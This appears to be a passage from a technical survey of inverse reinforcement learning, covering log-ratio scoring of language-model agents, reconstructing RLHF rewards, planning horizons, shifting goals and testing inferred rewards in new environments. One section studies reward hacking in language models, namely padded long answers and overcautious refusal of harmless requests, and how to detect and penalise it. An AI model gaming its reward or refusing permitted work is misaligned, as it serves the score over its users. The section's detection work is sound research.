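Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use the log-ratio to score *agents*, language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and talking to users. They call it the *progress advantage*. The usual way to score individual steps is to train a separate network, which requires people to label the steps or the agent to retry from the same point many times. Retrying is impossible after some actions, such as sending an email.

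Earlier work treated the log-ratio as a reward, which requires predictable transitions. Oh and colleagues prove that the log-ratio equals the advantage even when a tool or a user responds unpredictably. They argue that the result also covers algorithms that clip the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of using an explicit penalty. If every ratio stays within ε of 1, the divergence between the policies is at most about ε²/2. However, algorithms such as PPO clip each update against the policy just before it, so many small updates can move the model far from the original reference. A small divergence also doesn't establish that the log-ratio equals the advantage.

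In practice, Oh and colleagues leave out λ and compute log π − log π_ref for each token. They combine the token scores into a score for each step, for example by taking the mean or the minimum, and then combine the step scores in a similar way. In the first test, each agent attempted each of 447 tasks eight times, and they used the score to select one attempt per task. The tasks covered tool calls, online shopping, office and banking chores, and airline customer service. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the four benchmarks.

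| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| One attempt without random sampling | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| Best of three confidence measures | 31.4 | 55.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a network trained to check reasoning steps | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Most of the gain came from shopping and airline service. On tool calls, the progress advantage only matched a single attempt without random sampling, and on the chores it did slightly worse.

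These figures are also optimistic, because Oh and colleagues tried 25 rules for combining the scores and reported the best one for each setting. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, so a success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the best of 25 rules will look good partly by chance. The progress advantage still had the best average rank of eight methods when they used one fixed rule for all settings, but they chose that rule using the same tasks.

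The second test measured how well the progress advantage predicted success on airline and retail service tasks. It used AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across four models, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87 on airline tasks and between 0.66 and 0.72 on retail tasks. Oh and colleagues also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, to judge the same trajectories, and it did much better than the progress advantage on retail tasks for three of the four models. One model solved only six airline tasks (12%), and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

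They also measured how well each policy's probabilities predicted success on their own. The average AUROC was 0.68 for the trained model alone and 0.70 for the reference model alone, compared with 0.73 for the log-ratio, so much of the signal was present before reinforcement learning.

A third test used the lowest-scoring step to guess where a failed multi-agent task had gone wrong. On one of two sets of tasks, this method did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such errors.

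Nobody outside the developers knows the true training reward of these public models, so the benchmarks show that the score can be useful on separate evaluation tasks, but not that it recovers the original objective. The reference model is also often wrong. Oh and colleagues used the published base model in most cases, but engineers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good responses before starting reinforcement learning. The log-ratio then combines the effects of both stages.

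To measure how much a wrong reference hurts selection, Oh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on two puzzle games with known rewards. They selected one attempt out of 128 for each of 64 new puzzles. In Sokoban, where moves always have the intended effect, the true reference led to a successful choice every time, while using the base model as the reference improved on random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where a move works as intended 80% of the time, the true reference did no better than the alternatives, and all of them fell far short of a perfect choice. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the random moves.

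Even here, they measured whether the chosen attempt succeeded, not how close the score was to the true advantage. They say their assumption of near-optimal training is hard to falsify for public models, and they call for controlled experiments on how good the approximation is.

### Reconstructing the reward from samples

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compare the two models' responses instead of their probabilities, so the observer only needs to be able to run both models. The output is a separate reward network that scores complete responses. The algorithm, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, has three steps:

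1. The observer gives both models the same prompt and collects one response from the later model and four from the earlier one.
2. The reward network assigns a score to each of the five responses.
3. Training adjusts the network so that a softmax over the scores gives a high probability to the later model's response.

Bayes' rule explains why this recovers a reward. If there are only two possible responses, A and B, the later model might be three times as likely as the earlier one to write A and half as likely to write B. When each model has written one of them, the probability that the later model wrote A is 3 / (3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.86. To predict this probability, the network must score A higher than B by log 3 − log 0.5 = log 6. The scores therefore converge on the log-ratio of the later model's probability for the whole response to the earlier model's, plus a constant for each prompt. If RLHF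 reached its optimum, this log-ratio equals the true reward divided by λ, again up to a constant for each prompt. Because these constants can differ between prompts, the scores can rank responses to the same prompt but aren't comparable across prompts.

Beigi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on each of five existing reward models, then trying to reconstruct the reward from 50,000 sets of responses. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards averaged 0.865 and ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. In their introduction, they claim at least 0.89 in every case, which contradicts these results. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. They don't say whether they used new prompts for this test or calculated the correlations separately for each prompt.

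### Training a new model on the reconstructed reward

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a reward is safe to optimise. Two rewards can agree on nearly all responses, but training a model on one of them may push it towards the few on which they disagree. To check for this, Beigi and colleagues took the model from before reinforcement learning, trained it on the reconstructed reward with the original PPO settings, and compared it with the original RLHF model.

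If λ was 0.1, the reconstructed reward is ten times as large as the true one, and training on it with the same penalty would change the log-odds ten times as much as training on the true reward. An observer therefore has to rescale the reconstructed reward or use a penalty that adapts to the size of the change.

The table gives the results, with GPT-4 as the judge of which response was better.

| Policy | True reward | Divergence from the original RLHF model | Win rate against the original |
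|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 0.046 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the original's responses | 3.78 | 0.044 | 38.5% |
| PPO on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 0.018 | 49.6% |
| Original RLHF model | 4.55 | 0 | 50.0% |

The new policy achieved about 94% of the original's gain in true reward, and GPT-4 rated the two almost equally. Training also cut the divergence from the original by about half, but this is less impressive because the divergence was only 0.046 to begin with. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without fitting a separate reward, came closer to the original on every measure. An observer who only wants a copy of the model therefore doesn't need the reconstructed reward, which is useful instead because the observer can analyse its components.

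This check used a new training run, but the run started from the same checkpoint and had the same goal. Beigi and colleagues also gave both policies general-knowledge and mathematics tests, and the two scored about equally. The results show that the new run preserved general abilities, but they don't show that the reward would produce the right behaviour on a different kind of task.

### How far the reward exposes reward hacking

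*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its score in ways its designers didn't want, for example by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. To look for this, Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward network's last layer is linear, the reward is approximately the sum of these features' contributions.

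The observer also needs roughly 100 to 500 responses already labelled as hacked. The method flags a feature if it raises the reward on these responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as repetition and unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, including stock refusal phrases.

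The flagged features separated hacked responses from others with an AUROC of 0.88 for excessive length (compared with 0.79 for a simple heuristic), 0.86 for excessive refusal and 0.91 for an artificial case. A precision above 90% appears in the abstract but in none of the tables. Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without reducing refusals of harmful ones, which suggests that the features contributed to the problem.

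Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs labelled examples, which limits it to kinds of hacking someone has already anticipated. The reconstructed reward can show that caveats raise the score, but a person has to decide whether the caveats are padding or useful warnings. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Recovering a reward for less toxic text

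Joselowitz and colleagues, in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), ran a similar forward check on two much smaller models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained both with PPO on a known reward that favored relevant, less toxic text. To recover the reward, they used 750 toxic sentences to represent the model before RLHF and 750 non-toxic ones to represent it after. They froze the language model and trained one linear layer on top of it to score the non-toxic sentences higher by a set margin.

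On 500 new sentences, the recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it appears, because the training sentences were already sorted by toxicity, and a classifier could learn the distinction from them without any information about what RLHF had rewarded. However, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50% when the original RLHF had gone badly, so the result depended partly on how well that training had worked.

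Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards in a new round of RLHF. The table shows how often the models produced toxic text in response to RealToxicityPrompts, a separate set of prompts, over 15 runs.

| Training | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original RLHF | 6.7 ± 0.4% | 22.2 ± 1.2% |
| RLHF on the recovered reward | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 22.3 ± 0.6% |
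| RLHF on a reward recovered from poor RLHF | 16.5 ± 3.2% | 23.6 ± 0.5% |

Training the smaller model on the recovered reward roughly halved its toxicity, as training on the true reward had. The original training reduced the larger model's toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so matching that result is not a demanding test. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a modified form of inverse reinforcement learning to detoxification and reports better results than earlier inverse methods.

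Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the training data. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model classified the test sentences about equally well but assigned very different scores. Some gave toxic text a large penalty, while others gave non-toxic text a large bonus. The researchers consider this variety a strength, because a user can choose the reward that suits a task or average several. But the rewards aren't interchangeable in a new training run, even if they rank every sentence in the same order. A reward with a wider gap between toxic and non-toxic scores will outweigh more of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and classification accuracy doesn't show which gap matches the original objective.

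## How accuracy changes as more history is observed

A longer action history reduces some errors in an estimate of an agent's utility but not others. For example, more test sentences of the same kind might not have shown which of the rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered was closest to the original.

The film viewer can illustrate four kinds of error. Suppose she chooses each evening between a thriller and a comedy, the thriller is really worth 1 more to her, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. Once she knows her own taste, she will pick the thriller 88% of the time. For now she believes the difference is only 0.6, so she picks it 77% of the time. The observer sees her pick the thriller on 14 of 20 evenings, or 70%, and infers a difference of ½ log(0.70/0.30) = 0.42. Of the 0.58 error, 0.40 comes from her mistaken belief and 0.18 from chance.

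If the observer wrongly assumes β = 1, the estimate doubles to 0.85, which happens to be close to the true difference of 1. As the agent learns and the record grows, the share of thrillers among her choices approaches 88% and the estimate approaches 2, so more history makes this observer less accurate. Even with the right β, the observer could not separate the agent's enjoyment tonight from the value of what the choice leads to.

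| Source of error | In the example | Effect of a longer record |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 70% thrillers instead of 77% | Shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n choices |
| The learner's own remaining error | She believes 0.6 instead of 1 | Shrinks only if she keeps learning |
| Ambiguity of the reward | Enjoyment now and enjoyment later fit the same choices | Remains if she only repeats the same choices |
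| Wrong model of the learner | β = 1 instead of 2 | Remains, while the observer becomes more confident |

### Evidence from a fixed policy

If the policy never changes, the observer can ignore the second error. For two candidate rewards, R₁ and R₂, taking logarithms turns the Bayesian update used for the walker into a sum:

log-odds after t actions = log prior odds + Σ log(π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the policies the two rewards predict and the sum runs over the observed actions. If R₁ is the true reward, each visit to state s adds on average the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₁ to π₂ in that state. This divergence is zero where the two policies agree and positive where they differ. Over a long record, the log-odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate equal to the average divergence across the states the learner visits.

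After the fork in the walker's route, where a step north had probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under the other, the divergence is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9 = 1.76 per step, so three steps are usually enough to move the odds from even to beyond 99 to 1. If the probability of choosing a thriller is 0.73 under one reward and 0.70 under another, the divergence is only 0.0022, and reaching 99 to 1 takes about 2,100 choices on average. Even then, there is about a 6% chance that the odds still favour the wrong reward. Halving the difference between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of choices required.

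Observing more history never changes the log-odds between a reward and its potential-shaped version. When neither of two candidate rewards is correct, the log-odds shift towards the one whose predictions diverge less from the learner's actual behaviour. An observer can then become almost certain of a wrong reward because the alternative fits even worse.

### A bound for a learner that is still improving

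For a learner whose policy is changing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error of the averaging estimator, which finds the reward function whose Boltzmann policy matches the learner's action frequencies so far. In a problem with a single state, the largest error for any action after n observations is at most

(2 / βκ) × √(2 log(2kT/δ) / n) + (1/κ) × f(n)/n.

Here k is the number of actions, T is the length of the episode, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. f(n) is an upper bound on the sum of the learner's own errors about the rewards over its first n steps. κ is the lowest probability of any action, either in the observed frequencies or in the policy of a learner who knows the true rewards. The bound applies once the learner has tried every action.

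The first term covers sampling noise and the second covers the learner's own error. The proof has three steps:

1. It compares the observed frequencies with the average of the policies that produced them. The difference is due to chance, and a standard inequality limits it even though each policy depends on what happened before.
2. It compares that average policy with the policy of a learner who knows the rewards. An error of e in the learner's beliefs changes any action's probability by at most βe/2.
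3. It converts errors in probability into errors in reward, which multiplies them by at most 2/(βκ). This cancels the β from the second step, so β does not appear in the second term.

With three actions, β = 2, κ = 0.1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 10 × √(28/n), which equals 5.3 after 100 observations and 0.53 after 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every action is never wrong by more than 0.5, so a bound of 5.3 is uninformative and a bound of 0.53 is still slightly worse than guessing. Reducing the sampling term to 0.1 would take about 350,000 observations, with T raised to match.

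The estimator can be much more accurate than the bound guarantees. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0 and the learner already knows them, the estimated difference between the first two has a standard error of about 0.16 after 100 observations and 0.016 after 10,000. The bound is much larger because it has to hold at every step of the episode and for any sequence of policies that satisfies the assumption on f, and because it converts probabilities into rewards at the least favourable rate.

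The second term shrinks faster when the learner learns faster. If f(n) = √n, the term is 1 after 100 observations and 0.1 after 10,000, so sampling noise dominates throughout. If f(n) = n^0.9, the term only falls from 6.3 to 4.0 over the same range. Beyond a certain point, better statistics help an observer of such a slow learner very little, because most of the remaining error comes from the learner.

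A checkpoint that gives the exact action probabilities removes the sampling term. It also shows the learner's latest belief, whereas a prefix mixes that belief with all the earlier ones. For example, if the learner's error at step t is 1/(2√t), its average error over the first 100 steps is about 0.09, but its error at step 100 is 0.05. However, the assumption limits only the sum of the errors, so the error at any one checkpoint could be unusually large.

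In a problem with several states, the sampling term for each state depends on how many times the learner visits it. A state that the learner visits on 1% of steps has a hundredth of the data, so its sampling term is ten times as large as it would be if the learner visited it on every step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues multiply the error in each state by the square root of its share of visits before adding the errors up, so this state's error is weighted by a tenth. They consider this fair because the observer has less evidence there. But the total can then be small even when the errors in rarely visited states are large, which may matter if the learner later moves to an environment where those states are common.

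Some methods bound only the total error over all T steps, so the latest estimate may not be the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can instead average all the estimates, and the result has at most their average error if the measure of error is convex, as the norm distance is. The best-response distance is not convex. For that measure, the observer can choose the action that looked best most often, but this multiplies the bound by the number of actions.

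### Choices that are nearly certain

The factor κ makes the bound much worse for a learner who rarely makes mistakes. For two actions whose true utilities differ by 1, the table shows roughly how many choices an observer who knows β needs to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.1.

| β | Probability of the better action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 510 |
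| 2 | 0.88 | 240 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

Noise obscures the difference between the actions when β is low. At a high β, the learner almost never takes the worse action, so nearly every observation is redundant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that a β that rises over time could represent fading exploration. Such a learner would make few informative mistakes late in its record.

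### Accuracy by share of the episode observed

When an observer must recognise a goal from a list, researchers often report accuracy for different shares of the episode observed. Elhadad and colleagues did this when they tested GRAIL on walks through a nine-by-nine grid. Some walkers took a shortest route, and others followed the same route but turned needlessly left and right before each action. The researchers compared GRAIL with GRAQL, which learns action values for each goal from its reward instead of imitating earlier walks.

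The table gives F1 scores for six candidate goals, averaged over ten tasks. A goal's F1 score combines the share of guesses for that goal that are correct with the share of walks to that goal that the observer identifies. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Shortest route: 10% seen | 20% | 30% | Needless turns: 10% seen | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAQL | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
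| GRAIL, behavioural cloning | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GRAIL, adversarial imitation | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GRAIL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Every score rose as the observer saw more, and in all but one case most of the gain came between 10% and 20%. The needless turns lowered GRAQL's scores most. After 30% of a walk with turns, it did little better than after 10% of a shortest route. In the park test, GRAQL's score stayed between roughly 0.3 and 0.5 as the observed share rose from 20% to 40%, because GRAQL gave the opening steps the same value for both goals. The observer could not use more such steps to tell the goals apart without a better model of the walker.

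These averages are imprecise, and the score of 0.84 for behavioural cloning has a standard deviation of 0.17 across the ten tasks. The averages also depend on how many goals are on the list. With 10% of a shortest route observed, adversarial imitation scored 0.71 for two goals, 0.64 for four and 0.58 for six. An observer who has to act during a walk does not know what percentage of it has passed, because they do not know when it will end.

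### Limited data and a shorter planning horizon

When the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state shows what it does there, so the sampling uncertainty comes from states missing from the record. If each observation is drawn independently and uniformly from 100 states, the probability that a given state is missing is 37% after 100 observations, 5% after 300 and below 1% after 500.

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu adapt a result by Metelli and colleagues (2021) to show that if the true reward fits the expert's real policy, some reward close to the true one also fits the estimated policy. The two rewards need to differ only on actions that the estimated policy takes and the expert does not. For a given confidence level, the bound on this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed state–action pairs.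 The result guarantees that the estimated feasible set contains a reward close to the true one, but not that the observer will choose it.

Xu and colleagues then ask how far ahead the observer should assume that the expert plans. The obvious answer is to use the expert's true discount factor γ₀, but they show that a smaller one, γ̂, can give better results when data are limited. Let H = 1/(1 − γ₀) and h = 1/(1 − γ̂) be the corresponding planning horizons, so that a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 and 0.99 gives 100. The observer plans with the inferred reward over the shorter horizon, and the resulting policy falls short of the expert's by at most

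2h²R_max √(log(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N) + (H − h)R_max,

where R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the assumed horizon. (Their theorem and its proof differ by a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which makes little difference.)

The first term is the error from inferring the reward from limited data, which grows with the horizon. The second is the error from planning over too short a horizon, which falls to zero when h reaches H. If we call the square root c and treat it as independent of the horizon, the sum is smallest at h = 1/(4c). With a logarithm of 100, the best horizon is 5 for 20,000 observations and 50 for two million, so it becomes ten times as long with a hundred times as much data.

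The bound explains why there is a trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With R_max = 1 and H = 100, no policy can fall short by more than 100, and the bound in the example with 20,000 observations is 97.5. Xu and colleagues also argue that a longer horizon makes more policies possible, starting from a single policy when the discount factor is zero. This does not seem to hold for the set of policies as they define it. Any policy is optimal at every discount factor, including zero, if the reward is 1 for each action it takes and 0 for all others. The claim would need a narrower class of rewards. The trade-off remains even without this claim, because the factor h² also grows with the horizon.

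The experiments used two standard algorithms on four kinds of grid world, with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each algorithm, the selection procedure fitted a reward to 80% of the data using each of 20 smaller discount factors, then chose the factor whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the other 20%. The final error was the number of states in which the policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data, and the selection procedure came close to the best possible choice.

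The best discount factor was high with very little data, fell sharply as the data increased, and then gradually rose. The bound accounts for the rise but not for the high starting point. Xu and colleagues suggest that when the observer has seen very few states, a long horizon helps it generalize to nearby states, and that this benefit outweighs the risk of overfitting. With abundant data, one of the algorithms needed only a very short horizon, because it could match the expert's action in each state separately.

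All these tests measure agreement with the expert in the same environment. An observer who assumes a short horizon may have to count the value of later rewards as part of the immediate reward, as with the slow first half of the film. That can improve the predictions but make the account of what the expert wants less accurate.

### Goals that change

More history can also mislead an observer when the agent's goal changes. For example, a mouse at a maze junction might have water to its left and its nest to its right. It goes left 90% of the time when it is thirsty and 10% of the time when it wants to go home. If each goal applies half the time, the share of left turns approaches 50% as the record grows. An observer who assumes a single reward will become increasingly sure that the mouse is indifferent, even though it strongly prefers one side under each goal.

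Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, fit several rewards to one record, one for each goal. Their method, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network that keeps a running memory of the trajectory and gives each goal a probability at each step. The observer alternates between two tasks. First, for each step, the observer multiplies the network's probability for each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Then the observer retrains the network to predict these weights and refits each goal's reward, counting each step in proportion to its weight for that goal.

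The method was tested on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid. The agent headed for a goal, but each time it hit a barrier it became more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner instead. After c barriers, the probability of switching was 0.15c, up to a limit of 0.9. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on a hidden count of the barriers it had hit. The table gives the average error in the value of each state under each of the agent's two aims.

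| Method | Rewards fitted | Error for reaching the goal | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, in which the next goal depends only on the current one | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Inverse action-value iteration | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |

Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but their figures show that one of the single-reward methods did better on the main goal. That method failed on the second goal, as one would expect if it had averaged over both. PRISM's advantage over HIQL on the main goal is smaller than the spread between test runs.

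PRISM was applied to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. The log-likelihood of new data rose from −0.87 with one reward to −0.65 with three. If these are averages per action, as their size suggests, the typical probability that the model assigned to the mouse's actual move rose from 42% to 52%. The three rewards corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring.

The score kept rising up to six rewards, the most tested, so it does not establish how many goals the mice had. In a separate test on robot arms, Sheng and colleagues found that with five or more rewards, the additional ones picked out brief adjustments of the gripper instead of recognisable aims. The network also receives the action taken at each step when it assigns a goal to that step. If the reported scores used those assignments, part of the gain could come from having already seen the action.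 PRISM works on complete trajectories, so these results do not show how soon an observer could detect a change of goal from only the steps seen so far.

### Information missing from the record

The learner may also act on something the observer cannot see. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure but the data set omits blood pressure, an observer will conclude that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice 25% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the inferred advantage of B is log 3 ≈ 1.10. Data from more patients would make this estimate more precise, but no doctor has the preference it describes. No policy based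 on the recorded information can match more than 75% of the decisions.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing. The observer first fits one reward to all episodes. The observer then keeps this reward fixed and adds, for each episode, the smallest adjustment that makes the actions look close to optimal. A large average adjustment suggests that the experts knew something important that the record omits.

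The experiments used a simulation of cancer treatment and real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. Within each data set, the episodes stayed the same and only the features visible to the observer varied.

| Data and visible features | Actions matched by one reward | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulation, four of five features | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
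| Cancer simulation, three of five features | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulation, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Hiding useful features lowered the accuracy of the single reward, and the adjustments grew to compensate. Adding weakly predictive features to the intensive-care data changed almost nothing, so the size of the adjustment seems to reflect how useful the missing information is, not how many variables are missing. The higher accuracy in the third column is weaker evidence because the observer fits each adjustment to the same episode whose actions it then explains. With enough freedom, an adjustment could encode the whole sequence of actions, so the observer could match the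 actions well without recovering the correct reward. The method also assumes that the experts are close to optimal, so it attributes real mistakes to missing information.

The rest of the episode can sometimes substitute for the missing feature. In one simulated navigation task, a hidden variable made the agent turn the same way, left or right, at two successive junctions. An observer who knew only the agent's position matched 59.6% of the actions near the junctions, but one who also remembered the first turn could have predicted the second. The average adjustment was 1.1 in this version of the task and 2.7 in another version where the two turns were independent.

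### When the observer's model is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which each extra day of observation strengthens a mistaken conclusion. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing it brings a reward that two observers try to estimate. She cares about the result but puts the work off until the last day. One observer assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. The other also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which immediate effort weighs so heavily that a person keeps planning to start tomorrow.

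After six days of waiting, the first observer is very confident that finishing is not worth the effort to Alice. When she finishes on the ninth day, this observer's estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it was before the first day, because the only remaining explanation is that her choices were very noisy. If the record had ended a day earlier, this observer would have remained confident in a wrong estimate. The second observer never becomes confident that Alice does not care.

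Long-term plans create a similar problem even without procrastination. In another example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly on 99% of the days. An observer who understands the plan but gets some details wrong may do worse.

Suppose the first observer gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, and the second gives the agent's actual action a probability of 0.95 every day, including the last. After 99 days, the evidence favours the first observer by about 59 to 1. On day 100 the first observer's prediction fails, and the odds shift to 1.6 to 1 in favour of the second. If the second observer's daily probability had been 0.94, the evidence would still favour the first observer's wrong explanation. Almost all the useful evidence comes from day 100, which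 any shorter history omits.

More data of the wrong kind does not solve this problem. Steinhardt and Evans point out that online services mostly hold short fragments from many different people, but understanding a long-term plan requires following the same person for a long time. If two people act differently on the same day, they may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Long records of one person can also be systematically incomplete, as when a website logs a student's reading every night but not the exam she is reading for.

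They consider the objection that an observer who understands the plan should also predict its details better, such as which chapters the student reads before an exam. They find this reasonable but warn against relying on it, because simple statistical models of language had predicted the next word better than models based on grammatical structure. One remedy they suggest is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrate on getting those right. In the boring-task example, the observer would give more weight to what happens on day 100.

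## Testing the inferred utility in new environments

Suppose an animal in a cage with two buttons always presses the left one and gets food. A reward for pressing left explains this as well as a reward for food does. A longer record cannot separate the two explanations, because every press is on the left and brings food. Their predictions differ only if someone rewires the buttons so that the right one delivers the food. Once the animal learns of the change, it should keep pressing left if its reward is for pressing left, and switch to the right if its reward is for food.

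Most of the experiments described so far, including the forward checks on language models, kept the same environment or the same kind of task. Such tests can expose a reward that fails to reproduce the old behaviour, but not one that reproduces it for the wrong reason.

### The procedure

A stricter test has five steps:

1. The observer infers a reward from a prefix or a set of checkpoints, and uses only those data to settle details such as β.
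2. The observer freezes the reward.
3. The observer chooses a fresh environment, one that supplied no data for the inference. It may differ in its layout (where things are) or in its dynamics (what the actions do).
4. The observer computes the best policy for the frozen reward under the new transition probabilities.
5. The observer compares the result with the true reward, with the learner's own behaviour in the new environment, or with both.

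The second step is easy to get wrong. If the observer raises the inferred reward for food after seeing the animal switch to the right button, the new reward will fit the rewired cage, but the observer will not have predicted the switch. To find out how much history is enough, the observer can repeat the test with rewards inferred from the first tenth, the first half and all of the record, freezing each reward before testing it.

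The frozen reward must also apply to the new environment. A reward table with an entry for each square of one maze has no entries for a larger maze. A reward based on features, such as whether food is present, carries over only if the observer chose the right features.

### Three outcomes to measure

If the observer knows the true reward, the most direct measure is regret. Dividing it by the regret of a random policy makes different environments comparable:

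normalised regret = (best return − return obtained) / (best return − random return).

If the best policy earns 10, a random one earns 2 and the policy planned with the inferred reward earns 8, the normalised regret is 0.25. An average over environments can hide a serious failure, since a regret of 0 in nine environments and 1 in the tenth averages 0.1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the largest regret across environments. Outside simulations, the observer rarely knows the true reward, which is needed to calculate regret. A wrong reward can also have zero regret. For example, the reward for pressing left has zero regret in any cage where the left button delivers the food.

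The second measure is how well the frozen reward predicts what the learner does, scored for example by the average log-probability of the learner's choices. This works for people and animals as well as programs. However, it assumes that the learner knows how to get what it wants in the new environment. An animal that has not discovered the rewiring will press left even if it cares only about food. Easy choices can also inflate the score, because almost any reward predicts that a walker will continue along a street with no turnings.

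The third measure compares the inferred reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one table from the other would penalise harmless differences, so the observer first has to remove them. *Equivalent-policy invariant comparison*, or EPIC, does this for rewards that depend on the move from s to s′. It replaces each reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E averages over states S and S′ and an action A drawn from fixed distributions. If R is only a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), this expression is zero, so shaping disappears from the comparison. The observer then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

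*Standardised reward comparison*, or STARC, is a family of distances that also account for the transition probabilities. In one version, the observer replaces each of the two rewards with a list of the advantages it gives to every action under a fixed policy, such as random choice. The observer then rescales both lists to the same magnitude and measures the distance between them.

The original and shaped rewards for the two-part film show how STARC and EPIC differ. With random choice as the fixed policy, both rewards give advantages of −1.25 for the slow film, 1.25 for the comedy, 5 for the second half and −5 for switching off, so the STARC distance is zero. If the service withdraws the second half, only the first night's choice remains. The original reward then gives advantages of −3.5 and 3.5, and the shaped one gives 1 and −1. After rescaling, these are opposites, so the distance is as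 large as possible. An observer who calculates it only in the old environment will miss this. EPIC ignores the transition probabilities and gives a distance of 0.29 for the same two reward tables if all four choices count equally. This shows that the rewards differ, but not which changes to the environment would make the difference matter.

### Baselines and useful changes

The observer should also test a policy that imitates the learner's old behaviour. If it does as well in the new environment as a policy optimised for the inferred reward, the test provides no evidence that inferring a reward helped. This comparison is necessary because an inferred reward, such as the log-policy reward, can merely encode the learner's old policy.

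The candidate rewards must also lead to different choices in the new environment, so repainting the cage would not be a useful test.

| Change to the cage | Choice if the animal wants to press left | Choice if it wants food |
|---|---|---|
| New paint | Left | Left |
| Only the right button delivers food | Left | Right |
| Both buttons deliver food | Left | Either |
| Neither button delivers food | Left | Either |

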